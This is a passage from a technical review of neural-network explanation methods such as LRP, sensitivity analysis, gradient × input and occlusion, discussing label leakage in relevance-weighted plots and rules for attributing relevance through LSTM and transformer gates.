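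Arras and colleagues found that dimension-level LRP was significantly better than TFIDF at the 0.05 level, and that the two-word network's best index was higher than the support vector machine's best, 0.7978, at the weaker 0.10 level. They report no significance test of LRP against SA. LRP was ahead of SA in all six comparisons, which makes a small real advantage plausible, but the three networks share their training and test posts, so the six results are not independent.

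Dimension-level SA looks much less orderly than dimension-level LRP in the two-dimensional plots, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses all 300 dimensions loses less than one percentage point of accuracy when SA replaces LRP. SA's vectors apparently hold nearly as much information about the topic, but more of it lies outside the two directions plotted.

### How the target class enters the vectors

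Arras and colleagues call the vectors unsupervised because the true labels play no part in making them. The predicted labels do, however, and they are correct for about four posts in five. Gradient × input, which is close to LRP in this network, shows how much of a prediction can pass into the vector. If gₜᵢ is the slope of the class score with respect to xₜᵢ, then gradient × input gives Rₜᵢ = gₜᵢ · xₜᵢ, and the dimension-level vector becomes

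dᵢ = Σₜ gₜᵢ · xₜᵢ².

For SA, with Rₜᵢ = gₜᵢ², it is

dᵢ = Σₜ gₜᵢ² · xₜᵢ.

Gradient × input keeps the sign of the slope and squares the embedding, while SA squares the slope and keeps the sign of the embedding. Because only the slope depends on the target class, the signs in the gradient × input vector come from the class and those in the SA vector come from the words.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier that adds up the embeddings and multiplies the sum by class weights. The slope is then the same for every word. In this example, class A has the weights (1, −1) and class B has the weights (−1, 1). One short document contains words with the embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 1.9), and a second contains words with the embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2.1). The score for A is 0.1 in the first document and −0.1 in the second, so the classifier assigns the first to A and the second to B, both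 by a very small margin. With the predicted class as the target, the summary vectors before scaling are as follows.

| Weights | First document (A) | Second document (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (3, 2.9) | (3, 3.1) |
| SA, dimension level | (3, 2.9) | (3, 3.1) |
| Gradient × input, word level | (1.1, −0.71) | (−0.9, 1.31) |
| Gradient × input, dimension level | (5, −4.61) | (−5, 5.41) |

Weighting by gradient × input puts two nearly identical documents on opposite sides of the plot because their target classes differ. If A is the target for both, the second document's dimension-level vector is (5, −5.41), close to the first document's.

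The newsgroup network is not linear, but a similar argument applies. Under gradient × input, each filter acts only through the two-word window that max-pooling selects. It adds to dimension i the product of the weight connecting it to the target class, its own weights for that dimension, and the squared embedding values of the two words. Because the squares are never negative, the target class and the filter fix the sign of each term. The post determines which words are in the window, how large their squares are and whether the filter is active. Posts with the same predicted class therefore share a pattern of signs, filter by filter, whatever words they contain.

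This is inferred from the formulas, and neither newsgroup study tested it. It is a second possible explanation for LRP's tight clusters at dimension level, the first being that LRP finds more meaningful words.

The index values are also compatible with it. If the summary vectors contained only the predicted class, each post's neighbours would be the other posts with the same prediction. Most of those posts belong to that class, so the nearest-neighbour classifier would repeat the network's predictions and score the same 80.19%. The index for dimension-level LRP was 80.76%. The 25 dropped posts could explain part of the difference, because if the network had misclassified all of them, its accuracy on the rest would be 80.46%. The remaining difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.41 points, and choosing the best K after seeing the results also raises the index a little. In the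 other two networks, the index exceeds the accuracy by almost the same amount, 0.66 and 0.59 points.

An index this high does not prove that the vectors contain only the prediction. TFIDF vectors over the whole vocabulary, which involve no target class, reached 0.7592 in the same study, so the words alone can account for a high score. SA also scores much higher than uniform weights, although its vectors do not inherit the sign pattern, probably because it gives zero weight to the words that max-pooling ignores. But SA's choice of words also depends on the target class, since the filters with the largest weights for that class produce the largest slopes. A good explanation of a sci.space prediction should pick out words about space, and a sum of such words will lie close to other sums of the same kind. The index is therefore high whether the weights pick out relevant words or merely encode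 the predicted class in the vector.

### Label leakage in other explanations

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call the general problem label leakage. It occurs when an explanation made for a chosen class makes that class look more likely than the full input justifies. In their example, a hospital discharge note contains the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation for the class "will be readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against the class. A reader who sees only the highest-scoring words sees "chest pain" without "denies", and might take a readmission risk of 55% for one of 80%.

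The information an explanation leaks depends on how its target class is chosen. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the explanation uses the true label, a few selected features can predict that label better than the whole input does. They tested seven common methods, including integrated gradients, on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries. With the true label as the target, many exceeded full-input performance on all three datasets. Imperfect evaluation models could produce some of this excess, but it was much smaller for methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all classes, so the team considers leakage the main cause.

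If the explanation uses the predicted label, it cannot add information about the true label on average, because the prediction is a function of the input. It can still overstate the evidence for the predicted class on particular inputs. The newsgroup vectors fall under this second case. Jethani and colleagues did not study LRP or summary vectors, and the leakage they studied comes from hiding features rather than reweighting them, so their experiments support the argument about the plots only by analogy.

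### Film reviews and toxic comments

The 2019 plots by Arras and colleagues use the true label. They built word-level or dimension-level summary vectors for sentences from film reviews, using a recurrent network that sorts the sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive. They compared a plain average of the embeddings with averages weighted by occlusion, gradient × input, LRP and contextual decomposition, a method specific to this type of network. They judged the LRP plot the most structured. In it, neutral sentences lay between the positive and negative ones, and the very positive sentences were shifted from the positive ones in the same direction as the very negative sentences were from the negative ones.

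They chose the true class as the target because the network classifies only 46.3% of the sentences correctly, and they recommend the predicted class for practical use. Using the true class affects how to interpret the plot, because the weights then depend on the correct labels. A plot that arranges the sentences neatly by true sentiment therefore contains information that the network's predictions do not.

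Arras and colleagues also plotted the network's last hidden state, from which it computes the class scores, and found that the plot looked much like that of the plain average. They then multiplied each hidden value by its relevance and counted the resulting plot among the structured ones. If the output layer is linear, the relevance of a hidden value hᵢ under LRP is approximately wᵢhᵢ, its contribution to the score of the true class. Multiplying this by hᵢ gives wᵢhᵢ², so every coordinate takes the sign of its weight for the true class, as in the two-document example. Some of the structure in that plot must therefore come from the label.

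Risch, Ruff and Krestel (2020), in *Explaining Offensive Language Detection*, applied the explanatory power index to classifiers of toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They changed the index so that its nearest-neighbour classifier learns and predicts the class that the network assigned to a comment, not the true class, in order to separate the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the network. They also balanced the two classes, so chance performance is 50%.

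| Classifier | Weights | Index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | None (embeddings alone) | 84.74 |
| Recurrent network | LRP | 99.67 |
| Recurrent network | LIME | 99.48 |
| Recurrent network with attention | Attention | 92.04 |
| Support vector machine | TFIDF | 87.59 |
| Support vector machine | LRP | 93.38 |
| Support vector machine | LIME | 93.14 |
| Naive Bayes | Word probabilities | 82.29 |

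LIME removes words from a text, fits a linear model to the classifier's responses, and uses that model's coefficients as relevance scores. It takes up to forty times as long as LRP, and the two are practically tied here. An index of 99.67% means that the network's decision can be recovered almost perfectly from the summary vectors. This is expected whether or not the relevance scores identify the right words, because the scores are computed from the same output as the decision. The attention weights, which do not depend on the predicted class, gave a lower index. This is consistent with the decision leaking into the relevance scores, but the network with attention is a different model, and Risch and colleagues note that its attention often falls on punctuation in harmless comments.

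Risch and colleagues plot the comments with t-SNE instead of principal components. t-SNE keeps near neighbours in the original space close together, but it does not preserve directions or distances between distant groups. The toxic and harmless comments form separate groups under LRP and LIME. The toxic ones also split into several smaller clusters, which Risch and colleagues suggest could reveal finer types of toxicity. These clusters are more interesting than the separation, because a two-class prediction can explain why toxic and harmless comments lie apart but not why the toxic ones divide further. The clusters could still come from something as simple as shared swear words.

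### Controls that could separate leakage from meaning

The most direct control is to use one target class for every document, as Arras and colleagues did for their word lists. The choice of target could not then reveal a post's predicted class in its summary vector, because the target would be the same for every post. Researchers could compute the index for each of the twenty classes and average the results. Jethani and colleagues accept a fixed class as a sensible use of class-dependent explanations, though they regard the best way to evaluate such explanations as an open question. A high index would be good evidence that the scores pick out meaningful words, but a low one would be hard to interpret, since relevance for sci.space may have little to do with what distinguishes hockey from baseball.

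A second control would assign each post a random target class and run the nearest-neighbour classifier twice, once to recover the true topic and once the random target. Chance accuracy with twenty classes is 5%. High accuracy on the random target would indicate that the vectors encode the label used to make them, and high accuracy on the topic as well would indicate that they also encode meaning. Repeating the test with LRP, SA and gradient × input would show whether the sign of the slope matters as much as the formulas suggest.

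An easier check would use the existing vectors and compute the index only on the roughly 1,490 test posts that the network misclassified. If the vectors contained only the predicted class, they would place these posts among the wrong neighbours, and the index should be close to zero. Any substantial accuracy would have to come from the words.

Shuffling the topic labels does not help with this problem. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, use such a test on unweighted vectors. To rule out chance, they reassign the class labels at random 1,000 times and check whether the real difference between classes exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Vectors with a leaked label would easily pass this test, because the leak gives them a real connection with the class.

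### What two components leave out

Even without leakage, a plot shows only the two directions of greatest variance, and a classifier may rely on others. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to output two independent features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. The leading components show clear clusters for the simple feature and hardly any trace of the complex one. Someone who had only the plot would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the complex feature.

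Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, plotted hidden states of the language model Llama 3.2-1B as it labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative, varying the number of labelled examples in the prompt. On the SST-2 sentences, the two classes at first separated only along the third component, which a standard two-component plot omits. With four examples in the prompt, they separated along the first component. On another set of reviews, called MR, the classes separated along the first component from the start. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts, because many SST-2 items are fragments such as "video, and" with no clear sentiment, so other properties dominate the variance until the examples make the task clear.

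Researchers who need the relevant direction therefore often look well beyond the first two components. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) computes 150 components and selects the one that best separates two languages, regardless of how much variance it explains. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) keeps 64 components and finds that a linear detector loses less than one percentage point compared with the full space. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a detector using 100 components does about as well as one using every dimension. Principal components can be an efficient summary, but these results rely on dozens of components and do not justify keeping only two.

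The scale of the vectors can also dominate a plot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the variance in each layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In layers 3 to 6, the first component holds 92–93% of the variance, compared with 4–5% in untrained copies of the model. After the model's final normalization, which rescales each vector, the share is 6%. A plot of the middle layers would therefore look almost one-dimensional, possibly for reasons unrelated to the content of the text. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for the effect of scale by correlating the first component with the length of the vectors, then repeating the analysis with all vectors scaled to length one. The newsgroup plots include this scaling. The film-review plots use whitening, which rescales each component to the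 same variance, so they don't show whether one component accounted for far more of the original variance than the other.

Scaling whole vectors does not help when a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension of the hidden states accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model. The top five account for about 19%. Dimension-level weights from gradient × input should make the imbalance worse because they square the values. If the gradients are equal, a dimension with values three times as large as another's counts nine times as much.

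The leading component may also reflect something other than the text's topic. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at certain layers changed the format of a model's answer to a direct reply, while removing the top three changed the reasoning.

### Plots without a target class

Recent studies of transformers usually plot hidden states without relevance weights. These plots don't use a target class, so they avoid the leakage described above. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) projects sentence vectors from the second-to-last block of a LLaMA 3.1 model for news topics and film reviews, and finds that the concepts it extracts cluster around the average vector of the class they support. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) plots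 hidden states from two models at the layers where a linear detector of false answers works best, and the classes separate clearly along the leading components. Because the layers were chosen for their separability, the plots add little independent evidence for the detector's result.

Ponde and colleagues compared easy and difficult distinctions in two models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, using 100 sentences per class. They divided the distance between classes by the average distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. Computer science and Shakespeare formed distinct clusters, with ratios of 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT-large. Information security and the theory of computation also separated, with ratios of 1.36 and 1.51. Hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election were completely mixed, with a ratio of 1.01 in both models. But in GPT-OSS-20B, the vectors for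 the two groups of tweets spread differently around their average (p = 0.025), which the plot did not show. The difference was not significant in BERT-large (p = 0.13).

Unweighted plots have the opposite weakness to relevance-weighted ones, because they can show information that a model represents but doesn't use to classify. For instance, a model might separate posts by writing style but not use style when it assigns a topic.

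### Choosing directions by relevance

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, change the criterion instead of the vectors. Their principal relevant component analysis looks for the directions that contribute most to a class score, whether or not the data vary much along them. For each input, it takes the activations a of some layer and a context vector c, which is the relevance of each activation divided by its value. For gradient × input, c is simply the slope. The relevance of a set of directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, is

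R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc).

The method chooses perpendicular directions of length one that maximize the average of R. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix E[acᵀ + caᵀ], where E denotes the average over the data. If c equals a, this is ordinary principal component analysis without centring.

Suppose the first activation is 3 in half of the documents and −3 in the other half, the second is always 1, and the class score is twice the second. Without centring, ordinary principal component analysis selects the first activation because its mean square is 9 and the second's is 1, even though the score depends only on the second. The context vector is (0, 2), so the average relevance is 0 for the first direction and 2 for the second, and the relevance-based analysis selects the second.

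Chormai and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They restricted the explanation to a single direction, removed image patches in the resulting order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score fell. Lower values mean a faster fall. For one VGG16 network explained with LRP, their method scored 5.36, the ordinary first component 7.92, a random direction 9.28 and all directions together 5.97. Their direction was the best single direction in all six combinations of network and explanation method, but in one case its lead over the ordinary component (3.80 to 3.89) was far smaller than the error margin of up to 0.42. In another network, the ordinary component did worse than a random direction (6.64 to 5.46).

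They find the directions separately for each class, using that class as the target for all the images, so differences between targets cannot create clusters. The same calculation would work on the newsgroup network, with word embeddings as activations and slopes as context vectors. Projecting the unweighted embeddings of all the test posts onto the two most relevant directions for sci.space would show whether those directions separate posts about space from the rest.

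## Recurrent networks: film reviews and an arithmetic task

LRP and gradient × input were nearly the same calculation in the newsgroup network, so the deletion tests there could not show whether LRP's backward redistribution adds anything. The two methods differ more in recurrent networks, which multiply signals by one another. The ε-rule does not cover multiplication, so researchers have proposed several rules for it. In one film-review classifier, LRP with one of these rules found influential words about as well as deleting each word in turn, while LRP with another did no better than chance.

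### Why gates need their own rule

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each word to the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores these numbers in memory cells. At step t, it computes a candidate value gₜ from the current word's embedding and the previous output, using the hyperbolic tangent, so gₜ lies between −1 and 1. From the same inputs it computes three gates with the sigmoid function, so they lie between 0 and 1. The memory cell and the output are then

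cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ).

The forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old memory remains, the input gate iₜ controls how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate oₜ controls how much of the memory reaches the output. A linear layer computes the class scores from the final output.

The ε-rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it does not apply to the product of a gate and a candidate. If the gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8, their product is 0.4, and neither factor contributes a separate part of it. Gradient × input multiplies each factor by the derivative of the product with respect to that factor, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the gate and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the candidate. The two relevances add up to 0.8, twice the product, so relevance is not conserved.

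### Four ways to divide a product

LRP studies have used four rules to divide the relevance R of a product between its two factors, the gate z_g and the source z_s. The last column of the table gives each factor's share when z_g = 0.9, z_s = −0.5 and R = 1.

| Rule | Gate receives | Source receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-takes-all | 0 | R | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | R · z_g / (z_g + z_s) | R · z_s / (z_g + z_s) | 2.25 and −1.25 |
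| Absolute | as above, with absolute values | as above, with absolute values | 0.64 and 0.36 |
| Half | R / 2 | R / 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, apart from the effect of any stabilizer, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over another. The proportional rule treats the factors as if the network added them. The shares it assigns become very large when the source is close to the negative of the gate. In their film-review experiments, Arras and colleagues had to raise its stabilizer from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep it numerically stable.

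The source-takes-all rule comes from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determines how much of the source reaches the later layers and so how much relevance comes back. For example, suppose one word adds 2 to a memory cell, the forget gate then halves the memory, and the next word adds 1. The cell holds 2 · 0.5 + 1 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, each word receives 1. The forget gate receives nothing, but it has halved the first word's share. These reductions multiply over time. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every step, about 12% of a word's contribution remains after 20 steps. However, if the second word caused the forget gate to close, the rule gives that word no credit for doing so.

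Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument. Let u and v be the inputs to the gate's sigmoid σ and the source's hyperbolic tangent. They model the relevance of the product as σ(u) · tanh(v) · c, with c treated as a constant, and expand it around the nearest point where it is zero. The sigmoid is never zero, so at that point v is zero and u is unchanged. The gate's first-order term is then zero, and the source's is σ(u) · v · c.

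This term matches the modelled relevance only where the hyperbolic tangent is nearly a straight line. At v = 2 it is about twice the modelled relevance. The match would be exact if the source had a ReLU or no activation function. If the source were a sigmoid too, the argument would point to a different division. The argument therefore supports source-takes-all as an approximation for the standard LSTM, but not for every product in every network.

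### The 2017 film-review study

In 2017, Arras and colleagues compared source-takes-all LRP with SA on the 2,210 test sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Their classifier was a five-class bidirectional LSTM, which processes each sentence once forward and once backward. The 2019 principal-component plots use the same network. Its accuracy is 46.3% with five classes and 82.9% when separating only positive from negative sentences.

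The heatmaps use the true class as the target. For "very negative" sentences, SA gave fairly high scores to "thrilling" and "must-see", while LRP gave such words negative relevance. LRP's score for a negation depended on the words that followed. With "very negative" as the target, "n't" counted against the class in a sentence with "waste" or "horrible" and in favour of it in a sentence with "worth" or "funny". The network labelled "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, although the true label is very positive. LRP marked "fails" as strong evidence against the true label.

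Arras and colleagues later averaged LRP scores over many short phrases built from word lists. In negated praise such as "not good", which the network classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for that class and the positive word −1.4. In phrases such as "very good", the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the positive word 4.5. They kept only phrases that the network had classified as expected, so these averages show how LRP distributes relevance when the network handles negation correctly, not how often it does so. When they negated a negative word, the network classified only 1% of the phrases as neutral and the rest still as negative or very negative.

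For the word lists, the 2017 study scored all the test sentences with "very positive" as the target and collected the extremes.

| | SA | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent |
| Lowest relevance | into, what, that, a, do | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little |

The two methods' word lists looked equally sensible for the newsgroups, but not for the film reviews. Sentiment labels lie on a scale, so a strongly negative word such as "lackadaisical" can greatly affect the "very positive" score and therefore rank highly under SA. LRP's ten highest-ranked words also include "screen" and "wall", which are not obviously praise. These may be errors of the method or quirks of the classifier, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

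Arras and colleagues then deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. As with the newsgroup posts, they deleted the highest-ranked words from correctly classified sentences and the lowest-ranked words from misclassified ones. LRP had the largest effect in both cases, and SA did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences. They also tried an LRP variant that divides the biases among the inputs, as in the 2016 newsgroup study. It performed slightly worse than the version that leaves relevance with the biases.

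They also measured where in a sentence the relevance falls, using the 1,104 sentences with at least 19 words. Forget gates give more weight to the words a network has read most recently, but this network reads in both directions, so the effect should roughly cancel out. But for every target class except "neutral", most of the relevance was in the second half of the sentence. The team suggests this is because reviewers tend to describe a film first and judge it at the end.

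### The 2019 comparison

The 2017 study compared LRP only with SA. In 2019, Arras and colleagues used the same classifier to compare all four product rules with gradient × input, occlusion and contextual decomposition.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, in *Beyond Word Importance*. The method splits every memory value and output into a part that comes from a chosen word or phrase alone and a part that involves the rest of the text.

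1. Write each gate and candidate as a sum with one term per input. For tanh(y₁ + y₂), the term for y₁ is the average of what it adds when it comes first, tanh(y₁), and what it adds when it comes second, tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂). With y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, the two terms are 0.40 and 0.60.
2. Multiply out the products of these sums. A product of two terms from the phrase belongs to the phrase. A product of one term from the phrase and one from the surrounding text belongs to the rest.
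3. Multiply the phrase's part of the final output by the weights of the target class to get the relevance.

A word's score therefore excludes interactions with its context. In the Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the decomposition is only approximate, because words interact nonlinearly.

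Murdoch and colleagues validated their word scores by comparing them with the coefficients of a linear classifier. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for other methods. Arras and colleagues object that the coefficients are not a suitable standard, because a linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use.

In their own test, they removed one, two or three words per sentence and averaged the change in accuracy. They rescaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and probability-based occlusion scores 100. The first column of results is for correctly classified sentences and the second is for misclassified ones.

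| Method | Highest-ranked words removed | Lowest-ranked words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, source-takes-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| SA | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |

In the first test, replacing SA with gradient × input gains 31 points, and replacing gradient × input with source-takes-all LRP gains another 31. The sign and size of the input therefore account for half of LRP's lead over SA. The other half must come from how LRP handles gates and activation functions, since gradient × input and LRP treat the linear layers alike. The newsgroup studies could not provide this evidence for LRP's redistribution.

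It is evidence for only one version of LRP, however. The other three rules all scored below SA in the first test, and two of them were no better than random removal. All four versions use the ε-rule in the linear layers, so they differ only in how they treat products. The 2019 chapter extended the test to five deletions and found the three other rules almost equivalent to random removal. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites earlier work suggesting that LRP does not work well on LSTMs if the gates take part in the propagation.

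### A scale set by occlusion

Occlusion based on probabilities blanks each word in turn and records how far the probability of the true class falls. The test removes words and records how far accuracy falls, so for the first word removed the two are almost the same experiment. Arras and colleagues chose occlusion as the reference for this reason, expecting it to give the most informative ranking. A score near 100 therefore means that, on a test closely resembling occlusion, removing the words a method chooses lowers accuracy about as much as removing the words occlusion chooses.

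The advantage is greatest when few words are removed. Suppose a class score is 3 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, and all three words have the value 1, so the score is 3.5. Blanking either of the first two words alone doesn't change the score, because the other substitutes for it. Occlusion therefore ranks the weak third word first, while another method might rank the two strong words first.

| Words removed | Score with occlusion's ranking | Score with strong words first |
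|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion is ahead after one word is removed but far behind after two, so it is not an upper limit. A method that recognised such substitutes could score above 100. A test that stops at three words gives considerable weight to the first removal, where occlusion is strongest.

The second column has another bias. Occlusion based on class scores gets only 50 there, although it blanks the same words as the probability version. As in the newsgroup tests, accuracy also depends on the scores of rival classes, which only the probability version accounts for. LRP, gradient × input and contextual decomposition also explain the score of a single class, so the score-based version is the fairer reference for them. Source-takes-all LRP matches it, at 49 to 50.

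LRP computes its scores without removing any words, so its 97 in the first test is stronger evidence than the same result would be for a form of occlusion. LRP also takes much less computation than contextual decomposition, which, like occlusion, needs a separate forward pass for every word.

### Adding and subtracting

Film reviews have no known correct relevances, so Arras and colleagues also trained LSTMs on an arithmetic task whose correct relevances follow from the task itself. Each input is a sequence of number pairs, and one number in every pair is zero. At two random steps, a and b, the nonzero number (n_a or n_b) is in the first position. At all other steps it is in the second position, and the network should ignore it. The network must return n_a + n_b in one version of the task and n_a − n_b in the other. The numbers for addition can be positive or negative, with sizes between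 0.5 and 1, while those for subtraction are all positive.

The correct relevances are n_a and n_b for addition, n_a and −n_b for subtraction, and zero for all other steps. Each LSTM has one memory cell and 17 parameters. The team trained 50 of them for each version, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001, and tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table gives the average correlation between each number and its relevance and, for subtraction, the share of total absolute relevance that falls on the two correct steps.

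| Method | Addition, n_a | Addition, n_b | Subtraction, n_a | Subtraction, n_b | Share on correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *1* | *1* | *1* | *−1* | *100%* |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, source-takes-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
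| LRP, half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, absolute | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Four methods give nearly perfect results on addition, but only gradient × input and source-takes-all LRP also do so on subtraction. The absolute and proportional rules locate the numbers no better than spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on the two correct steps.

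Arras and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the order of the inputs. A network can add the marked numbers without tracking which came first, but to subtract them it must use its gates to store whether one has already appeared. They suggest that occlusion fails because every training input had two marked numbers, so the network's output is unreliable when one is missing. Blanking an unmarked step also produces a pair of zeros, which never occurred in training. This may be why occlusion assigns three quarters of its relevance to steps that should have none. For contextual decomposition, they suspect that the gates are saturated, that is, on the flat part of the sigmoid, where splitting them into a sum becomes inaccurate.

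Occlusion fails on the arithmetic task because it correctly measures what the network does when a number is missing, which differs from the number's contribution to the original answer. The same can happen with a film review, where nobody can check the relevances against a known answer.

The arithmetic task is biased too, in favour of gradient × input. The correct output is a linear function of the two marked numbers, with a slope of 1 for one and either 1 or −1 for the other. The ignored numbers have a slope of zero. Multiplying each slope by its input gives the correct relevances, so gradient × input should pass whenever the network has learned the function accurately. The task is biased against SA, because its squared slopes are the same whatever the numbers are, so its scores cannot correlate with the numbers. The team left SA out of the table because it performed poorly. LRP's success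 is more informative, because its rule for gates does not follow the gradient.

That success also depends on how the network stores the numbers. The 2019 chapter reports that source-takes-all LRP gets worse when the LSTM has more than one memory cell, and suggests that such networks may also hold the numbers in their gates. The same can happen in the addition task when all the numbers are positive. Arras and colleagues regard the task as a minimum requirement. They see reason to distrust a method that fails it, but a method that passes may still not work on a more complex problem.

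### When the gates carry the evidence

The product rules rank in the opposite order on a game in the 2019 chapter. A player moves along a line, collecting a money bag and coins, and only coins collected after the bag count towards the reward. The team trained a simplified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, to predict the final reward. The network learned to open the input gate for coins once the player had the bag. Source-takes-all LRP assigned the bag no relevance, although no coin would count without it. The half and proportional rules both assigned it relevance.

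The best explanation method can differ even between networks that give the same answers. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of several LSTMs by hand, so that their workings were known. Two of them perfectly detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One network counts letters, and the other simulates an automaton that changes state after each letter. Hao removed the highest-ranked letter, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

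| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, source-takes-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The three methods give similar results in the counting network. In the automaton network, LRP and gradient × input do no better than chance because they assign relevance only to the last letter. These two methods differ on a third task, predicting the next closing bracket. The activation functions in that network are so saturated that gradient × input is zero everywhere, while LRP finds the matching bracket. Two methods that agree on one task may therefore disagree on another, even if both were correct on the first.

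### Gates in newer models

The half rule, which failed on the film-review LSTM, works well in some newer networks. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted LRP to Mamba, a recurrent-style architecture that multiplies one branch by a gate. They deleted words from film-review sentences in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, where higher is better. The half rule scored 1.978. Holding the gate constant, which amounts to source-takes-all, scored 1.577, less than the 1.721 from leaving the gradient at the gate uncorrected. According to them, the half rule does better because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient.

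The type of gate may also explain the reversal. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, which returns about 0.5 when its input is near zero. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.9 to a gate, for a total of 0.1, and the product has a relevance of 1, the half rule sends 0.5 to the gate and the ε-rule without a stabilizer divides it into 5 and −4.5. Gradient × input would give these inputs only 0.48 and −0.43. Mamba's gate uses the SiLU function, z · σ(z), which is zero at zero, so a small total produces a small gate and the shares stay moderate. The half rule's failure in the LSTM may therefore come from the sigmoid rather than the equal division, though neither study tested this.

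Most current language models contain similar products. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes SwiGLU layers, which multiply a SiLU gate by a second linear function of the same input, as standard in modern transformers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that without the half rule, relevance doubles each time a path passes through such a layer. After ten layers, it would be 1,024 times too large. *RelP* (2025) applies the rule to Qwen2 and Gemma 2, but not to GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no such gates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses it for gated layers.

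The source-takes-all rule from 2017 is still used in another part of the transformer, the attention layers. These layers multiply information from each word by a weight. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that treating these weights as constants is equivalent to applying the rule. A more recent variant, AttnLRP, instead divides the relevance equally between the weight and the information.

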